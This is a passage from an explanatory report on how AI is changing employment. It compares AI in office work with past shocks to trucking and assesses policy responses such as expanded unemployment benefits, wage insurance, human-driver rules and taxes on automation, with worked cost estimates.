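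| Older people starting | Some increase | No particular increase |
| Starting pay | Rises | Flat or falling |
| Vacancies | Hard to fill | Scarce, with many applicants |

The evidence so far favours employers' hiring decisions over workers' fear of AI as the explanation. In their earlier paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the change showed up more in employment than in pay. A 23-year-old programmer looking for work in 2024 had chosen the field before chatbots came into use at work, so fear of AI could not have kept that person out. If fear has an effect, it should appear later, as fewer students choose courses that lead to exposed jobs, and employers might then have to pay more.

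Young people who miss out on these jobs are not displaced workers because they never held one. Layoff counts therefore leave them out, and payroll studies have no old wage against which to measure their lost earnings. The nearest precedent is the girls who came of age after their city switched to dial telephones. They could find other work because offices and restaurants were hiring.

Experienced workers in exposed occupations seem safer for now, at least in France, where employers have adjusted by hiring fewer people. That is also the cheapest adjustment, but a firm that has already stopped hiring beginners can't make it again. If it later needs 20 percent fewer staff, it will have to cut people who have been there for years.

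### AI compared with the shocks to trucking

| | Motor trucks, 1910s and 1920s | Deregulation, 1980 | Yellow, 2023 | Driverless trucks | AI in office work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Modest decline, then half the jobs gone in ten years | Pay fell for over a decade | Days | Slow so far | Change in youth hiring within about four years |
| Breadth | One occupation | One industry | One employer | Long-distance driving first | Many occupations at once |
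| Licensing | No national licence | Licence still useful | Licence still useful | Licence of no use on automated routes | Protects some professions, such as law |
| Place | Cities | Nationwide, later within some states | Towns with terminals | Sunbelt motorways first | Wherever there are offices |
| Unions | Under 30 percent of teamsters | About 60 percent of for-hire drivers | Most employees | Few in truckload | Few in private offices |
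| Pay | Up 8 percent, then down sharply | Down, most for those who lost union jobs | Union premium at risk | Up in 2026, because of a shortage | No clear rise |
| Similar jobs | Truck driving, which about one in ten leavers took up | Non-union driving | Other carriers, few of them unionised | Local driving, often at lower pay | Many are exposed too |

The biggest difference between AI and past trucking shocks is that AI affects a broader range of jobs. Every group of displaced drivers could turn to work the shock had not affected, even if it paid less. In Sweden, people in declining occupations lost little over their careers partly because most of them changed occupations. A bookkeeper whose employer automates the accounts would look for work in payroll, insurance claims or office administration, but AI that can keep the accounts can probably do much of that work too. The bookkeeper may have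 to move further from familiar work than displaced truckers did, and older workers tend to lose most from such moves.

AI in offices could also spread faster than driverless trucks. Manufacturers have to build each truck, and a carrier whose tractors still run well may wait until they wear out. An office can give all its staff a new AI system in an afternoon. Reorganising the work around it takes much longer, as AT&T found when it automated its telephone exchanges, and that delay is most of the protection office workers have.

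A driver's licence helps its holder change employers, but it doesn't stop a carrier from using driverless trucks. Lawyers have more protection from AI because the law reserves some work for people with a licence. Paralegals and assistants in the same office have far less protection because no rule reserves their work for them.

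## Policy proposals for workers exposed to AI

A worker who loses a job to AI in late 2026 can usually claim up to 26 weeks of unemployment benefits but little other aid, because Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) no longer accepts new groups of workers. Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that AI has not yet caused widespread unemployment, but members of Congress have begun to prepare for it.

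| Bill | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Set federal minimum standards for unemployment benefits, cover more workers, and pay for up to 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5 percent | Senator Ron Wyden introduced it on 23 October 2026 with three Democratic co-sponsors |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Replace at least 75 percent of lost wages for 26 weeks, fund paid training, and tax technology companies | Senator Mark Kelly introduced it on 24 September 2026 with no co-sponsors |
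| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Make large employers report layoffs linked to AI | Introduced in 2025 |
| TAA Modernization Act | Revive TAA | Introduced in the House |
| SELF DRIVE Act | Set national safety standards for driverless vehicles, including heavy trucks | Introduced in the House by one Republican and one Democrat |

This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

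### Proving that AI cost someone a job

A scheme for workers displaced by AI needs a way to identify them. In the early 1980s, the Teamsters and GAO disagreed over how many truckers had lost their jobs to deregulation rather than the recession, and years of employment and freight data did not settle the question. Even an agreed total would not have settled individual claims, because nobody could have identified which laid-off drivers had lost their jobs to deregulation.

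Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) helped workers who lost jobs to imports, which are easier to trace than AI because they appear in customs records. Even so, a worker's chance of approval depended partly on which investigator got the petition. Suppose an insurer with 200 claims staff buys an AI system, loses a large client in the same year and lays off 40 people. The lost client may explain the layoffs, and the AI system may explain why the insurer never hires anyone back. A second insurer that uses no AI might then lay off staff because the first can undercut its prices. Those workers also lost their jobs to AI, but their employer's records would show no AI use.

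Employers' own explanations are weak evidence of whether AI caused a layoff. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. That may be true, but investors would probably rather hear about AI than about weak sales or past over-hiring. If blaming AI exposed a company to a tax, executives would have a reason to blame something else.

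Recessions make it harder to tell whether AI caused a job loss. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of job losses from automation come in the first year of a recession. If AI follows that pattern, most of the people it displaces will lose their jobs when the recession could explain the losses equally well, as it could for truckers in 1980.

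### Help that needs no proof of cause

One proposal is to help everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for doing this through unemployment insurance, which already exists in every state: "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders." Nobody knows which occupations AI will shrink, and forecasts have been wrong before. The article notes that Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that AI would replace radiologists, who are now in greater demand than ever, so a subsidy for displaced radiologists would have gone to the wrong people. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also favours help for people who lose a job "for any reason".

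Senate Democrats had already proposed wider unemployment benefits in 2025, arguing that the system had failed in the pandemic, according to the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) from Senator Bennet's office. A reform that helps people who lose jobs to either a pandemic or AI does not need to test why they lost them.

Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* notes that Congress designed unemployment insurance to cover temporary losses of income, not lasting changes in the kinds of work available. Wyden's proposal, for example, would trigger the full 52 weeks of benefits at an unemployment rate of 8.5 percent. Heavy truck drivers are a little over 1 percent of the American labour force, so if every one lost their job, the unemployment rate would rise by only about one percentage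 point. The full 52 weeks would protect workers in a deep recession but might not help those in a single collapsing occupation.

Wage insurance addresses the lasting part of the loss, which is lower pay in the next job. Horwitz and Moller (2026), in *AI Disruption Plan*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, propose it for workers who take a lower-paid job because of AI, so their version would still require proof that AI was the cause. *Resilient by Design* proposes an "AI Adjustment Insurance" that combines longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance for people displaced by AI. If joblessness became widespread and permanent, an income guarantee would take over.

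The government could probably afford wage insurance that covered displaced workers whatever the cause of their job loss. From 2023 to 2025, about 1.1 million people a year lost jobs they had held for at least three years. TAA's wage insurance cost about $3,100 per eligible person, so covering all of them on the same terms would cost about $3.4 billion a year. The cost might double or triple if more people claimed or if the payments were larger. Horwitz and Moller estimate that taxing investment income more like wages would raise roughly $40 billion a year. The larger risk is that employers would offer lower wages, and TAA was too small to show whether they would.

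A general scheme also has to reach eligible workers, which TAA often failed to do. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, partly to help unions recruit. Unions could well be better than state offices at telling members what they can claim. But most private-sector workers do not belong to a union, and no American trial has compared union-run and state-run programs.

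### Notice and reporting

Displaced workers who find a new job quickly lose much less in the long run. This is the best argument for enforcing or extending the 60 days' notice that federal law requires before a mass layoff, since two months of searching on full pay could help some people find work quickly. Notice would help less if people who find work quickly lose less because they already had better prospects.

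Advance notice of a layoff cannot close a pay gap, and it does nothing for young people whom firms decide not to hire. It also depends on the employer still being able to pay, as former workers at the trucking company Yellow found.

Layoff reports are meant to inform Congress rather than workers. In *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, GovAI, a British research institute, counts six bills on AI and jobs introduced between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of their provisions concern data collection or training. The reporting bills require attributing layoffs to AI, and GovAI questions whether anyone can do this reliably. A count of layoffs that employers blame on AI would mostly reflect which explanations suit employers.

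Two senators from different parties are also pressing for better data, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). Experts told the outlet that AI may change people's tasks more than it causes mass unemployment. Congress might learn more if employers added each worker's occupation to the pay reports they already send to the state. Researchers could then follow displaced claims clerks or truck drivers for years without anyone having to report why a job ended.

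### Retraining for the young, wage insurance for the old

Horwitz and Moller propose making apprenticeships as common as college and offering wage insurance to workers "over a certain age", such as a 56-year-old who finds a new job at a much lower wage. They give no evidence for dividing the policies by age, but some exists.

The evidence for retraining people while they are young is fairly good. Older people seem to gain about as much from each year of college, but they have fewer working years to earn back the wages they give up while studying.

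The case for limiting wage insurance to older workers is weaker. Researchers compared people on either side of 50 because the law set the eligibility age there, and no study shows that wage insurance fails for 35-year-olds. A permanent pay cut can cost a younger worker more in total than it costs an older one. An age limit saves money and leaves younger workers with a stronger reason to retrain, but neither is evidence that wage insurance works better for older workers.

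Wage insurance also does nothing for older workers who never find another job. Some of them would need a *bridge payment*, an income that lasts until their pension starts. New York's guaranteed income for dockers and Conrail's allowances worked this way, but both also paid people who might otherwise have taken other jobs. Paying only people aged about 60 or older who have searched unsuccessfully for a year would limit that problem, but no trial has tested such a payment.

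Pension credits would interfere less with job searches, because workers could receive them with or without a new job. But they are expensive. In the earlier example of a driver displaced at 57, eight more years of service would have been worth $192,000 in pension payments. Most office workers have retirement savings accounts rather than pensions, so the equivalent for them would be a few thousand dollars a year paid into the account.

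About 57,000 people regularly drove taxis or private-hire cars in Singapore in 2025, and passengers can already take free trial rides in driverless vehicles in Punggol. In *When self-driving vehicles become the norm, what will professional drivers do?*, Ho (2026) describes a driver who had been driving for over 30 years and knew no other occupation. Ho warns that drivers may have to retrain from scratch for different jobs. The American evidence suggests that such retraining would suit a 35-year-old better than it would suit the driver Ho describes.

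She also works for herself through a ride-hailing platform, so her income from fares would gradually shrink without anyone laying her off. She would not qualify for benefits that require a dismissal, just as American owner-operators do not. Wage insurance could still work if the platforms' payment records showed what each driver used to earn.

### Rules that keep a human in the cab

The Teamsters want to keep driving jobs rather than compensate drivers for losing them. In April 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules that allow driverless trucks weighing over 10,000 pounds. Teamsters California sued the department on 5 August, arguing that it had skipped a required study of the rules' economic impact. The union asked the court to strike down the rules, which would restore the state's ban on these trucks.

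R Street, a free-market think tank, concedes that the union may be right about the missing study, but says the remedy is to do the study. It argues that over 30 other states allow driverless trucks and that the industry will go there, leaving California's drivers no better off. It would rather see Congress pass the SELF DRIVE Act and replace the states' different rules with national ones.

The California Teamsters' figures for the jobs at risk in the state look too high. R Street reports the union's claim as more than 200,000 drivers, while *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) gives around 400,000 people. Viscelli estimated that up to 294,000 long-distance jobs were at risk nationwide, so either figure for California would require automating a great deal of local work too.

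R Street also tells the Teamsters that their early union recruited motor drivers and retrained men who had driven horses, rather than fighting the motor truck. That may be a fair account of the union, which survived and grew, but only about one in ten of the men who left horse teams in the 1920s was driving a truck or tractor in 1930.

Some freight would still come to California if the state kept its ban on driverless trucks, because goods for shops in Los Angeles have to get there. Carriers could run driverless trucks as far as Arizona and hand the trailers to human drivers at the state line, which would preserve some Californian jobs at a cost to Californian shoppers. Imports bound for other states are easier to divert to another port, as New York's dockers found when charges on cargo rose.

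The union's public argument is about safety. Reason's *The Teamsters Want To Keep Transportation Costs Higher* responds that Aurora had reported 20 collisions since 2021, none of them causing injuries, and that the union's real concern is jobs. Aurora's record is encouraging, but its trucks have covered far too few miles without a driver to compare their rates of serious crashes with those of human drivers.

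A rule that requires a driver removes most of the incentive to buy a driverless truck. Reason cites a McKinsey estimate that automation would cut operating costs per mile by 42 percent. A permanent rule would make shippers, and eventually their customers, pay the higher costs indefinitely. A rule that expired after ten years would protect today's 55-year-old drivers until retirement, and 25-year-olds would know not to count on the job.

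The Teamsters' contract with ABF Freight, which employs 7,000 drivers, bars driverless trucks until 2028 unless the union agrees to them. If it does agree, ABF may not lay off drivers or reduce the number of union jobs. The West Coast dockers' union made a similar bargain in 1960, when it could also trade its consent for job protections. Most truckload drivers have no union to negotiate such terms.

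### Taxing automation

Most proposals would help people after they lose a job. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that competing firms also automate too much, to their own cost as well as their workers'. In their model, N identical firms sell to customers who include their own workers. Replacing a worker who earns w with AI that costs c saves s = w − c. The displaced worker recovers a share η of the lost pay through a new job or benefits. Workers spend a share λ of their income on what these firms sell, so each job cut reduces the firms' combined sales by

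ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

When one of N firms automates a job, it bears only ℓ/N of the total loss ℓ, and its rivals bear the rest. Automation also gets harder, at a rate k, as a firm automates more of its jobs. If s is the saving per job before this added difficulty, a firm acting alone automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its jobs, while firms acting together would stop at (s − ℓ)/k. An agreement to hold back would collapse, because each firm gains by automating more, regardless of what the others do. A tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) on each automated job would make every firm face the full loss.

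The table applies this to ten firms that pay $60,000 per worker. It assumes that AI costs $18,000, workers spend half their income with these firms, and k is $60,000.

| Share of lost pay recovered | Lost sales per job cut | Jobs automated by competing firms | Jobs automated if firms acted together | Tax per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | $21,000 | 67% | 35% | $18,900 |
| 75 percent | $7,500 | 69% | 58% | $6,750 |
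| 100 percent | $0 | 70% | 70% | $0 |

The first row uses the share that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas chose for their illustration. The second is closer to what researchers have measured, since displaced workers lost about a quarter of their pay in both the Pennsylvania and the West German studies. These studies support the premise that workers recover only part of their pay, but at the measured rate the problem is about a third as large. It could be larger with AI if the jobs people would normally move to are also shrinking.

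Other assumptions also make the problem look large. The firms' output is fixed, so lower costs cannot expand the market. In trucking, cheaper freight after 1980 helped add hundreds of thousands of jobs. In the basic version of the model, owners spend none of their profits with the firms, though a later version relaxes this and the problem shrinks. The model also has no central bank to cut interest rates when spending falls. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that the effect may be too small to detect if displaced workers find new jobs quickly. They think falling profits alongside mass layoffs would be a sign of it, because cost-cutting technology normally raises profits.

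In the model, a proportional tax on profits or a basic income paid to everyone does not change how many jobs a firm automates, because neither alters the gain from automating one more. Wage insurance and successful retraining do reduce excess automation, because they raise the share of lost pay that workers recover.

Kelly's bill would tax digital advertising, AI use and AI firms' excess profits, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). Only the tax on AI use is closely tied to the decision to automate, but the other two could still raise money for displaced workers. So could Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, which would take a 50 percent public stake in large AI companies.

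Another bill would tax tokens, the units of text that AI systems process, and spend the revenue on construction and care jobs (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). A token tax is easy to collect but poorly targeted, because a clerk who uses AI to answer more letters pays the same rate as a firm that uses it to replace the clerk.

Driverless trucks would be much easier to tax because a state can count them and each mile without a driver is plainly automated. A truck that did the work of two drivers might cover 200,000 miles a year, so a levy of 5 cents a mile would raise $10,000 a year. Over five years, that would come to $25,000 for each driver replaced, whereas truckers got no such payment after 1980.

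### Two workers aged 55

A long-haul driver and an insurance claims examiner each earn $80,000 a year and plan to work until 65, but both lose their jobs at 55. The driver's carrier has moved the route to driverless trucks, and the examiner's employer now uses AI to settle most claims. Assume the driver finds another driving job within three months that pays 25 percent less. The examiner's prospects are harder to guess, so the table gives two scenarios. It leaves out inflation, tuition and the chance that either never works again, which would mean $800,000 in lost pay.

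| | Driver | Examiner, similar jobs available | Examiner, few similar jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time out of work | 3 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| New pay | $60,000 | $60,000 | $48,000 |
| **Pay lost by age 65** | **$215,000** | **$230,000** | **$392,000** |
| Ordinary benefits, at half of old pay for up to 26 weeks | $10,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Extra if benefits replaced 75 percent of pay | $5,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
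| Extra if benefits lasted 52 weeks | $0 | $0 | $20,000 |
| TAA's wage insurance, old terms | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |
| The same without its dollar limits | $20,000 | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| 60 days' notice, if the search starts at once | $10,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| One-year course that raises pay by 8 percent | −$2,000 | $13,000 | $33,000 |
| Human-driver rule for ten years | $215,000 | $0 | $0 |

Cash payments on this scale would cover only a modest part of either worker's loss. The human-driver rule would prevent the driver's entire loss by preventing the layoff, but shippers would have to pay for a driver they no longer need. The examiner has no equivalent protection because no law requires a person to settle an insurance claim.

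Wage insurance without its dollar limits would pay the examiner less in the harder case than in the easier one, because the two years of payments start when ordinary benefits run out and half of that time has passed before the examiner finds work. A better design would start the two years on the first day of the new job, though people might then search for longer.

The course looks best for the examiner who has few similar jobs available and gives up no wages by studying. That result depends on the 8 percent gain from college courses in the early 1990s. AI can now do some of the technical work those courses led to, and nobody has measured what a year of retraining is worth to someone displaced by AI.

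The driver's new wage is also an assumption, but surveys show what other driving jobs pay, and carriers were short of drivers in September 2026. For the examiner, the main unknown is whether employers will still be hiring for payroll, lending and other office work. The Dutch study of automating firms gives some hope, because it found no such losses when firms spent money on computers, but those computers could not read a claim and write the decision. An examiner might also find it easier to work past 65 than a driver, who has to keep passing a medical examination.

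Chatbots first displaced office workers at most about four years ago, but the payroll studies that measured lasting losses followed people for five or six years.
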